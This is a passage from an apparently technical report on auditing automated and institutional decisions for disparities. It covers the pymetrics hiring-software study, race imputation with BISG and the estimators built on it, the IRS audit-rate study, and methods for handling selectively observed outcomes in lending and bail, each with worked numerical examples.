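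Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, 25.9% of all the applications they made, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82. Dunham reports the 26% as a share of applicants, an easy mistake when one person can apply several times. Another 11,513 of the Black applicants' applications to these positions would have been recommended at the rate of the most selected group. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in only 5.3% of the positions tested, but the equivalent shortfall was 29,320 applications because far more Asian people applied.

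Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Computing and mathematical jobs had an average ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the threshold, although 16.7% of the positions failed after correction. Analysing race and gender together also revealed more than analysing either alone. Of the positions tested for Black women, 8.5% showed adverse impact against them, but those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications.

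### Rejection from every position

The study's second measurement follows individuals. Among people who applied to the same number of positions, *k*, the researchers calculated the share who received no recommendation at all. They compared it with a baseline, the share they would expect if each decision were independent of the others. For one applicant, the baseline is

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ

where each *q* is the proportion of all applicants that one of her chosen positions rejected. If her three positions rejected 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the probability that all three would reject her is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. The average of these probabilities over all the applicants is the baseline for the group.

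For every number of applications, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than they would have been if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8%. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected from independent decisions. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% expected. But only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The 84% of applicants who applied only once contribute nothing to the comparison.

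Some of the excess comes from the vendor's reuse of game results. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, so models that gave similar weight to the same features produced similar decisions. Identical models account for little of the excess, because few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

Differences in suitability could also explain part of the excess over the baseline, which gives every applicant for a position the same chance. If half of all applicants were strong candidates, whom any employer would reject 20% of the time, and half were weak ones, rejected 64% of the time, the average rejection rate would be 42%, almost the same as in the pymetrics data. Four employers deciding independently would all reject 0.2⁴ = 0.2% of the strong candidates and 0.64⁴ = 16.8% of the weak ones, or 8.5% of applicants overall. This is close to the 10% observed, even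 though the employers in this example share no software.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on total rejection. To support the baseline, they cite a field experiment with about 83,000 invented applications, in which total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But that experiment's designers made the applications equally appealing, so differences in suitability could not have raised the rate.

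*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* questions whether sharing an algorithm leads to rejection everywhere. If each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available, someone rejected by one firm may rank first at the next, because stronger candidates have already found jobs. This argument does not apply to the pymetrics recommendations, which depended on a fixed cut-off and not on who else had applied. It could apply to the hiring that followed, but mainly for people the software had recommended. The paper adds that rejection everywhere would be especially concerning if sharing an algorithm made it more likely for one race or gender. The pymetrics study does not show whether this happened, because it reports rejection everywhere only for applicants as a whole.

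### Replaying applicants through every model

Applicants rejected from every position they applied for may have chosen the wrong jobs. Most labour-market researchers cannot check this, because employers never assess people who did not apply. Software can assess them afterwards if the same input always produces the same score. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through 495 models. Because the company's systems had changed over the years, only 939 applicants had usable results. The least successful of these received recommendations from 52 models, about 11% of the total.

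Nobody applies for every job a vendor screens, so the researchers also built a more realistic set of options for each person. They took the models that had assessed her and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, if she had applied only through model 1 and someone else had applied through models 1 and 2, her set would include both. This expanded the average set from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew *k* models at random from each set and calculated how many people received no recommendation.

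The rate of total rejection fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the exact number of applications depends on a few applicants with very low chances and on repeated random draws. The rate is also an average across applicants. If the applicant with 52 recommendations had applied through 25 of the 495 models at random, she would have had about a 6% chance of receiving none. Several positions may use the same model, so real applicants might have to apply even more widely.

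In the notation used earlier, a replay fills in *D* for jobs a person never applied for, but it doesn't fill in *Y*, which is whether she would have done them well. The auditor also has to rely on the operator to run the right models. Auditors can check this by mixing in past applications whose original scores they already have and confirming that the replay reproduces those scores.

### Missing race, old data and later decisions

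The calculations by race leave out the roughly 60% of applicants with no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to impute it, and had no applicants' names to help them do so. They expect their results to understate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race, and could not test positions where too few applicants had reported it. This argument is convincing for the number of people affected but less so for the percentages, because people who report their race may perform differently from those who don't, and employers that allowed the vendor to ask may differ from those that refused. A simple check is to compare the selection rates of applicants with and without recorded race for each position. A large difference would suggest that the applicants with recorded race are not typical.

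The data end in December 2022, four months after another company bought pymetrics, so they cannot show how its models behave now. The results also may not apply to other vendors, particularly those that screen applicants using CVs instead of games.

Employers may also not hire everyone the software recommends, so the impact ratio for hiring can differ from the ratio for recommendations. In the constructed finance job, the software recommended 500 people from group *a* and 700 from group *b*. If the employer then hired 20% of those recommended from group *a* and 15% from group *b*, it would hire 100 and 105 people, and the impact ratio for hiring would be 0.95. If the two rates were swapped, it would hire 75 and 140, and the ratio would be 0.54. This affects how US agencies use such evidence, because under the guidelines they usually examine the whole selection process before any single component.

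Rejection by the software was probably close to final at pymetrics's clients, but managers with fewer applications to read may look further down the ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which candidates ranked in the bottom half reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. To calculate the impact ratio for hiring, an auditor therefore needs the employer's records of interviews and job offers as well as the vendor's scores.

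## Estimating disparity when group membership is not recorded

Bommasani and colleagues could not use names to impute the pymetrics applicants' missing race because they had none. Lenders and public agencies usually hold names and addresses, which an auditor can use to build an imputation model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to a group. The estimated gap between groups also depends on how the auditor uses these probabilities. Two common methods can give gaps of 40 and 100 points for the same records.

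### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard imputation model for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two sets of census figures: the racial breakdown of people with each surname, and the racial make-up of each small area. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group, surname) / P(place | surname)

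Census tables do not show where people of each race and surname live. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within each group, which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) identifies as a key assumption of the method. P(place | group, surname) then becomes P(place | group), the share of the whole group that lives in that place:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

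Suppose a borrower lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, half of them Black, and 40% of people with her surname are Black. The country has 300 million people, of whom 36 million are Black, so her neighbourhood contains 13.9 of every million Black people and 1.9 of every million others. Multiplying these rates by the surname shares gives 0.40 × 13.9 = 5.56 and 0.60 × 1.9 = 1.14, so the probability that she is Black is 5.56 / (5.56 + 1.14), or 83%. This is higher than 40% or 50% because both figures are well above the national share of 12%, and the formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

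An extension called BIFSG adds first names in the same way. If the borrower's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the probability that she is Black rises to 91%.

The independence assumption is often wrong. Relatives tend to share a surname and live near each other, so everyone in the neighbourhood with that surname might belong to one White family. BISG would still give each of them an 83% probability of being Black.

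Health researchers developed BISG, and financial regulators adopted it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to support a case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) examined why it might in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

### Three estimators

A person belongs to group *a* with probability *w* and to group *b* with probability 1 − *w*. The auditor wants to estimate the difference in selection rates between the two groups.

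The thresholded estimator turns probabilities into labels. The auditor picks a cut-off, such as 80%, and assigns people to group *a* if *w* exceeds it and to group *b* if 1 − *w* does. She drops everyone else and compares the selection rates of the two labelled groups. The borrower with an 83% probability counts as Black at a cut-off of 80% but is dropped at 90%.

The weighted estimator, also called the probabilistic estimator, keeps everybody and splits each person between the groups. Someone with *w* = 0.83 counts as 0.83 of a member of group *a* and 0.17 of a member of group *b*:

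weighted gap = Σ*wD* / Σ*w* − Σ(1 − *w*)*D* / Σ(1 − *w*)

The linear estimator is the slope of the straight line that best fits *D* against *w*:

linear gap = Σ(*w* − *w̄*)(*D* − *D̄*) / Σ(*w* − *w̄*)²

where *w̄* and *D̄* are averages. The slope is the predicted difference between someone who certainly belongs to group *a* (*w* = 1) and someone who certainly does not (*w* = 0), even if the data contain nobody of either kind.

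### Two lenders with known gaps

Chen and colleagues use two hypothetical lenders to show how thresholding goes wrong. Each has 200 applicants from two neighbourhoods. Group *a* makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so *w* is 0.7 for everyone in the first neighbourhood and 0.3 for everyone in the second.

| | Group *a* approved | Group *b* approved | Whole neighbourhood |
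|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only lender, high-income area | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Income-only lender, low-income area | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0% |
| Affirmative-action lender, high-income area | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73% |
| Affirmative-action lender, low-income area | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27% |

The income-only lender approves 70% of group *a* and 30% of group *b*. The affirmative-action lender favours group *b* within each neighbourhood, but still approves 55% of group *a* and 45% of group *b*, because more of group *b* lives in the low-income area.

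With a cut-off of 50%, thresholding labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as group *a* and everyone in the low-income one as group *b*. The estimated gap is then the difference between the neighbourhoods, which is 100 points for the income-only lender and 46 for the affirmative-action lender.

For the affirmative-action lender, the weighted approval rates are 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2% for group *a* and 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 27% = 40.8% for group *b*. The linear estimator divides the 46-point difference between neighbourhoods by 0.4, the difference in *w*, which gives a gap of 115 points, above the maximum possible gap of 100.

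| Gap in percentage points | Income-only lender | Affirmative-action lender |
|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 10 |
| Thresholded | 100 | 46 |
| Weighted | 40 | 18.4 |
| Linear | 250 | 115 |

### Where the errors come from

Two covariances account for the errors in the weighted and linear estimates. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Count *A* as 1 for group *a* and 0 for group *b*. Then, in large samples,

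weighted gap = true gap − average of Cov(*D*, *A* | *w*) / Var(*A*)

linear gap = true gap + average of Cov(*D*, *w* | *A*) / Var(*w*)

The group covariance, Cov(*D*, *A* | *w*), compares people with the same imputed probability *w*. It is positive if members of group *a* do better than members of group *b* who have similar names and live in similar places. The probability covariance, Cov(*D*, *w* | *A*), compares people within one group. It is positive if those with a higher *w* do better.

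The income-only lender treats neighbours alike, so its group covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is exact. Its probability covariance is 0.084, because members of either group do better in the high-income neighbourhood, where *w* is higher. Dividing this covariance by the variance of *w* (0.04) gives an error of 210 points in the linear estimate.

In each neighbourhood, the affirmative-action lender approves group *a* at a rate 10 percentage points lower than group *b*, so the group covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Dividing this by the variance of *A* (0.25) and changing the sign gives 8.4 points, which is the amount added to the weighted estimate. The probability covariance is 0.042, which adds 105 points to the linear estimate.

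Thresholding mixes the same two influences. Chen and colleagues' formula for its error in one group's selection rate simplifies to

error = *m* × (rate of outsiders given the label − rate of members given the label) + *u* × (rate of members given the label − rate of members without it)

where *m* is the share of people with the label who belong to the other group, and *u* is the share of the group's members who do not get the label. For group *a* at the affirmative-action lender, this is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.70) + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.18, which raises the estimated approval rate from 55% to 73%. The estimated rate for group *b* falls by the same amount. Of the total error of 36 points, 6 come from differences between neighbours, as in the group covariance, and 30 from differences between neighbourhoods, as in the probability covariance. At the income-only lender, all 60 points of error come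 from differences between neighbourhoods.

Real mortgage data followed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues imputed race from the census tract alone for about 17 million US applications from 2011–2012 that recorded applicants' race. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the group covariance was positive. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made thresholding worse, and it dropped 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction.

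Thresholding can also hide a disparity. If mislabelling is unrelated to the decision within each group, it mixes the groups and shrinks the measured gap between them. If 30% of the people given each label are mislabelled, as at the two lenders, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 0.10 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3), or 4 points. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) imputed race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. Some models had a measured disparity of 0.02 when the true figure was above 0.10. An auditor who uses thresholding therefore cannot assume that her estimate is too high.

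### Enclosing the true gap

The weighted and linear estimates are more useful together. If both covariances are zero or positive, the weighted estimate is too low or exactly right and the linear estimate is too high or exactly right:

weighted gap ≤ true gap ≤ linear gap

If both are zero or negative, the order reverses. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* and used it to build bounds. The result also requires *w* to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of people with *w* = 0.3 belong to the group.

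The income-only lender meets the condition. Its estimated range is 40 to 250 points, with an upper limit of 100 in practice, and the true gap is at the lower end. The affirmative-action lender does not meet the condition, because its group covariance is negative and its probability covariance is positive. Both estimates are too high, so the range of 18.4 to 115 excludes the true gap of 10. The auditor cannot detect this from her own data, since both covariances depend on group membership, which she does not have. She needs other evidence about their signs.

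### Race and tax audits in the United States

Elzayn and colleagues had such a source. They investigated whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record race, audited Black taxpayers more often than others. They had 148.3 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 (0.53%) for ordinary audits. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. First name, surname and small-area location were all available for 73% of returns, and they used whatever was available for the rest.

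In this study *D* = 1 is an audit, so a higher rate is worse for the taxpayer:

| Estimator | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 points | 2.9 |
| Linear | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 points | 4.7 |

The true gap lies between these estimates if both covariances are positive, as the researchers had reason to expect. Black Americans are less likely to be married than other Americans, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits over whether a child qualifies them for a tax credit. Names and addresses capture this difference only partly, which would make the group covariance positive. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range, which would make the probability covariance positive.

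To test these expectations, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which includes self-reported race. They found about 2.5 million matches and used 1.6 million of them in the covariance tests. Among taxpayers with the same imputed probability of being Black, the IRS more often audited those who reported being Black. Among taxpayers of the same reported race, it more often audited those with a higher imputed probability. Both results were very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller sets of matches in six other states gave similar results.

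The matched records also allow a direct check on the bounds. In the North Carolina sample, the actual gap was about 0.8 points, which lies between the recalibrated weighted estimate of about 0.5 and the recalibrated linear estimate of about 1.1. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population, the actual gap was 1.28 points, within the national range but near its top. Elzayn and colleagues also cite a working paper that confirmed the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments across the country.

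The headline range is narrower than the evidence justifies. In North Carolina, the share of taxpayers who were Black rose by only 8.3 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the imputed probability. Correcting for this raises the linear estimate from 1.34 to 1.62 points (dividing by 0.83) and lowers the weighted estimate to 0.77. With race imputed from location alone, the range was 0.70 to 1.74. None of these checks undermines the conclusion that the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often, but the ratio of 4.7 is not a firm upper limit.

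Much of the disparity occurred among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, a gap of roughly 2 to 2.9 percentage points. It selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. The researchers used random audits and simulated selection rules to investigate the cause of the disparity.

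For taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the two estimates were only 0.10 and 0.18 points. The researchers could not establish that the probability covariance was positive in that group, so the linear estimate may not be an upper bound. The actual gap among non-claimants in the North Carolina records was 0.20 points. A condition that holds for a whole population can fail in a subgroup, so an auditor who reports subgroup results has to test the condition in each one.

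### Bounds that assume less

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, asked what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about the covariances. She has one dataset with decisions and addresses and another with group membership and addresses, and cannot match individuals between them. Suppose a neighbourhood has a share *w* of group *a* and an approval rate *r*. The share of residents who both belong to group *a* and receive approval must then lie between

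max(0, *w* + *r* − 1) and min(*w*, *r*)

In the affirmative-action lender's high-income neighbourhood, 70 of 100 applicants belong to group *a* and the lender approves 73. Between 43 and 70 of those approved must belong to group *a*, because group *b* has only 30 members there. In the low-income neighbourhood, the number is between 0 and 27. Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approves between 43 and 97 of the 100 applicants in group *a*. It approves 100 people in total, so it approves 57 from group *b* in the first case and 3 in the second. Group *a*'s approval rate minus group *b*'s therefore lies between −14 and 94 percentage points.

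That range contains the true gap of 10, unlike the range from the weighted and linear estimates, but the auditor cannot tell from it which group the lender approves more often. For the income-only lender, the same method gives exactly 40 points, because knowing the neighbourhood is enough to know the decision. Bounds are also narrow when names and addresses predict group membership almost perfectly.

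Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to impute race. Every range they calculated included both the true gap and a gap of zero. The ranges were much narrower in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted patients' race well.

Elzayn and colleagues found that these bounds, when applied to the tax data, could not rule out that the IRS audited Black taxpayers less often than others. The bounds are even less informative when decisions are rare. The IRS audits so few people that in most neighbourhoods either all or none of the audited taxpayers could be Black. The gap in audit rates would be about 4.3 percentage points if all audited taxpayers in the country were Black, and about −0.6 if none were.

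Kallus and colleagues proved that their bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The tax study's narrower range therefore depends on its evidence about the covariances, which would not support that range if the matched voters differed from other taxpayers in relevant ways. An auditor might start with the Kallus bounds. If they exclude zero, she can report a disparity without defending a claim about people whose group she cannot see. Otherwise, she needs evidence like the North Carolina records before she can say more.

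### Recent evidence on imputation errors

Both kinds of bounds assume the imputed probabilities are correct, but BISG's errors are systematic. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records and cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. This is a serious problem in lending because these are likely the minority applicants with the best chance of approval. According to the same paper, Greenwald and colleagues found that imputation errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

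Surnames also mislead when women take their husbands' names. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) expresses the resulting bias as the product of three quantities: the share of women in a group whose married surname is associated with another race, how much less likely the imputation is to assign those women to their own group, and how much they differ from the group's other women. If these were 10%, 50 percentage points and 20 percentage points, the bias would be 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point. This would matter little beside a gap of 20 points but could account for most of a gap of 1 or 2.

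According to the paper, the bias should persist under BIRDiE, a method McCartan and colleagues published in 2025 to correct the weighted estimator. BIRDiE allows a nonzero group covariance but assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Women who take the surname of a husband of another race may differ from other women of their race in income or education, and their surnames would then carry extra information about the outcome, violating this assumption.

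Auditors outside the United States often cannot use BISG, because few countries publish a table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces that table with lists of names associated with each group and still produces calibrated probabilities. Auditors can combine it with BIRDiE, but they still need to know where members of each group live.

### Finding out people's actual group membership

Even a small set of people whose group is known makes imputation much safer, because the auditor can use it to check the signs of both covariances, as in the tax study. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to gaps in error rates. On voter records, its bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. The labelled people must resemble the rest of the population, or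 the covariances may have different signs elsewhere.

The auditor can use the same subset to recalibrate the probabilities. She fits a line that predicts actual membership from *w*, then replaces each *w* with the line's prediction. If the line were 0.02 + 0.83*w*, an imputed probability of 90% would become 77%. She should do this separately for any subgroup she reports. In the tax data, BIFSG seemed to underestimate the probability that people who claimed the tax credit were Black, though its probabilities were reasonably accurate overall.

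An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group membership could try the correction Zhu and colleagues propose, which uses three models to impute it. If the models make their mistakes independently, the auditor can infer how often each one errs from the pattern of agreements and disagreements among them. The models can be quite inaccurate, which the researchers consider an advantage because inaccurate models expose less about individuals. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, three models that all rely on surnames will tend to misclassify the same people.

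Asking people which group they belong to avoids having to impute it for those who answer. Meta, for example, began inviting users to disclose demographic information so that it could measure disparities. As with the pymetrics applicants, the auditor should compare the selection rates of people who answer and people who do not. If the respondents are numerous and representative, she can measure the gap among them without names and addresses.

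Linking decision records to official statistics can supply self-reported race for far more people, without depending on who chooses to answer a new survey. Researchers have already linked US tax records to race data held by the Census Bureau, mostly to study subjects other than tax. Legal and institutional restrictions prevented Elzayn and colleagues from doing this for their audit study, so they used voter registers instead.

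## Estimating errors when the true outcome was never observed

An auditor who knows every applicant's race still cannot calculate how often a lender wrongly refuses people of each race, because of selective labels, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines in bail decisions. In the notation used earlier,

recorded outcome = *Y* if *D* = 1, and blank if *D* = 0

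Lenders try to refuse the people who will default, so the applicants they accept are not a fair sample of all applicants. If lenders refused people at random, the missing outcomes would do little harm. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the difficulty as having to judge a decision system with data that come from the system itself.

### What accepted applicants reveal about everyone else

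Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. It accepts 600, of whom 60 default, and refuses 400. If it had accepted everyone, the default rate would have been

P(*Y* = 0) = P(*D* = 1) × P(*Y* = 0 | *D* = 1) + P(*D* = 0) × P(*Y* = 0 | *D* = 0)
= 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (unknown)

The unknown rate among refused applicants could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 6% and 46%. These worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the refused applicants. The distance between them always equals the refusal rate, here 40 percentage points, so collecting more applications would not narrow the range.

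Comparing groups only among accepted applicants can be misleading. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that the gap between groups can be zero among accepted applicants but not among all applicants. For example, one common measure is the share of good borrowers whom the lender accepts. Among accepted applicants, this share is 100% in both groups, so the gap is always zero regardless of how many good borrowers the lender refused.

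A lender that retrains its model on the borrowers it accepted can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example. Imagine that every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a certain trait, such as a long credit history. A model that starts with even a slight preference for the trait accepts only those 10%. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference as far as the model allows. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, the best model would have had no preference. The lender ends up rejecting 90% of good borrowers and sees no defaults among those it accepts.

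### Accepting some refused applicants at random

The most direct remedy is a lottery. Suppose the lender draws 50 of the 400 refused applicants at random and lends to them on its normal terms, and 35 repay. About 70% of its refusals were then mistaken, in the sense that the applicant would have repaid. The 95% confidence interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.13

or roughly 57% to 83%. The default rate had everyone been accepted is now about 18%, with an interval of 13% to 23% instead of bounds of 6% and 46%.

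A lender may have good reason to refuse a group of applicants even if most of them would repay. If one default costs the lender as much as it earns from five repaid loans, it loses money by lending to a group in which 30% default. The auditor can report that 70% of refused applicants would have repaid. To show that the lender should have accepted those applicants, she also needs evidence that it could have told them apart from the 30% who would have defaulted.

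The estimate depends on the draw being random, so staff can bias it by quietly replacing applicants who look very unlikely to repay. Applicants can also bias the estimate by turning down the offer. If those with better prospects have already borrowed elsewhere, the people who take the loan will be riskier than refused applicants in general.

This lottery also produced 15 defaults, which cost the lender money and left 15 people with debts they could not pay. A lottery in bail decisions would release defendants whom judges consider dangerous. Comparing groups requires many more acceptances, because with 25 people from each of two groups, the margin of error on the gap between their default rates would be about 25 percentage points.

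The lender can reduce its losses by sampling a smaller share of the riskiest applicants, as long as the auditor corrects for it. Suppose 200 of the 400 refused applicants were close to the cut-off. The lender accepts one in five of these, or 40 people, and 32 repay. It accepts one in twenty of the other 200, or 10 people, and 5 repay. Each person accepted from the first group represents 5 applicants and each from the second represents 20, so the estimated share who would have repaid is (32 × 5 + 5 × 20) / 400 = 65%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 37 / 50 = 74%.

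When outcomes are missing because an agency never investigated some people, it can inspect a random sample of them. Random inspections are easier to justify than risky loans, but they can still harm the people inspected. The US tax authority, for instance, usually freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes an organisation has already run something close to an experiment by assigning cases to decision-makers at random. Suppose the 1,000 applications were split randomly between two loan officers, 500 each. The strict officer accepted 250 people, of whom 15 defaulted. The lenient officer accepted 350, of whom 45 defaulted. The worst-case range for the default rate had everyone been accepted is 3% to 53% for the strict officer's applicants and 9% to 39% for the lenient officer's. Because both officers saw similar people,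 the overall rate must lie in both ranges, so the auditor can report 9% to 39%.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) calculates bounds of this kind separately for applicants with different recorded characteristics. The bounds require that cases are assigned to officers at random and that officers affect repayment only by accepting or refusing applicants. If a lenient officer also charges lower interest, her borrowers may default less often because of the lower rate, which would violate the second requirement.

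The auditor can estimate the default rate among borderline applicants by also assuming monotonicity, which means that the lenient officer would accept everyone the strict officer would. If so, the lenient officer's 100 additional acceptances produced the 30 additional defaults, and 30% of these borderline applicants default. Rambachan and colleagues consider this assumption particularly doubtful when the decision-makers being compared are human, since they may differ in skill as well as strictness.

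*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how differences in judges' skill can mislead a researcher. Three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and 600 of every 1,000 people are negligent. The harshest judge finds 590 liable, 570 of them negligent and 20 diligent. The mildest finds 510 liable, 330 of them negligent and 180 diligent. The harshest judge therefore finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer diligent ones, but a researcher who saw only the totals might think he had found the same people liable plus another 80.

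Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, tests a model on the people whom lenient decision-makers accepted. Suppose a lenient loan officer accepts 350 of 500 applicants, while a strict officer accepts 250 of 500 similar applicants and 15 of those 250 default. The auditor takes the lenient officer's 350 and removes the 100 whom the model rates as riskiest, which leaves 250. If 10 of them default, the model has done better than the strict officer. The auditor does not have to guess any outcomes, because she already knows whether each of the 350 defaulted.

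*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares stricter and more lenient judges using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges heard whichever cases came up while they were on duty. Within the same courthouse, weekday and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to how lenient their judge was. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3%, starting with the defendants a predictive model rated as highest risk.

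This is strong evidence that judges ranked defendants badly, but it covers only people whom lenient judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues had to predict how the defendants whom judges had jailed would behave if released.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

The usual imputation model for *Y* learns from accepted applicants and fills in outcomes for refused applicants who resemble them. Suppose the lender records only whether each applicant has a good or poor credit history:

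| Credit history | Accepted | Defaulted | Refused | Predicted defaults among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 | 5 |
| Poor | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 65 (16%) |

The model predicts that 16% of refused applicants would default, compared with 10% of accepted applicants, because more of the refused applicants have a poor history. The estimate from the lottery was 30%. The prediction is accurate only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables, or say that the outcomes are missing at random. This assumption fails if, for example, officers refuse applicants who mention that they are about to lose their jobs, without recording this.

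Kleinberg and colleagues relied on this assumption when they estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce the number jailed by about 42% without increasing missed court dates. They give evidence that judges' unrecorded information did not help much. A model trained to imitate the judges using only recorded characteristics chose whom to release better than they did. Whatever else the judges noticed, such as a defendant's appearance, seems to have made their decisions worse. Loan officers who interview applicants may have more useful private information, so an auditor should not assume the New York result applies to them.

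Imputation also requires some accepted applicants of every kind, which is a serious problem when software uses a fixed cut-off. Pymetrics recommended nobody who scored below 0.5, so a model trained on recommended applicants would have to extrapolate to people unlike any in its training data. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the consistency reflects expertise. An auditor who did this would assume that the experts' unanimous refusals were correct, which is often what she has been asked to check.

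When the auditor compares groups, imputation errors of the same size do not cancel out. Valdrighi and colleagues' work on long-term fairness, which studies how decisions change the people who apply later, gives a formula for the gap between groups in the share who would repay:

measured gap = true gap + (*r*ₐ × *e*ₐ − *r*ᵦ × *e*ᵦ)

Here *r* is a group's refusal rate, and *e* is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among the group's refused members. Suppose the true gap is 10 points, the model overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses 20% of group *a* and 60% of group *b*. The measured gap is then 10 + (2 − 6) = 6 points, because the auditor uses the model's estimates for three times as large a share of group *b* as of group *a*.

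An operator that tunes its system to this measured gap may shrink the number without treating people any more fairly. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays below a chosen limit if the measured gap and the imputation error are each below half that limit. Their algorithm estimates the error from people accepted under earlier versions of the policy, and steers the policy toward some decisions it would not otherwise make. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair as a system given everyone's true outcome. The algorithm would not work for a lender that applies a fixed cut-off every year, because some kinds of applicant would never be accepted.

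### Limiting what unrecorded factors can do

Worst-case bounds allow refused applicants to be as different from accepted ones as possible, and imputation allows no difference at all between people with the same records. Rambachan and colleagues let the auditor choose a position in between. In the simplest version of their method, she sets two multipliers, Γ₁ and Γ₂, and assumes that for every set of recorded characteristics *x*

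Γ₁ × *p*(*x*) ≤ P(*Y* = 0 | *D* = 0, *x*) ≤ Γ₂ × *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the default rate among accepted people with those characteristics. Setting both multipliers to 1 gives the imputed estimate. With Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 2, the auditor assumes that refused applicants are at least as likely to default as similar accepted ones, but at most twice as likely. Between 65 and 130 of the 400 refused applicants would then default, and the rate had everyone been accepted would be 12.5% to 19%. The lottery's estimate of 18% falls inside this range. With Γ₂ = 1.5 the top of the range would be 15.75%, and it would not.

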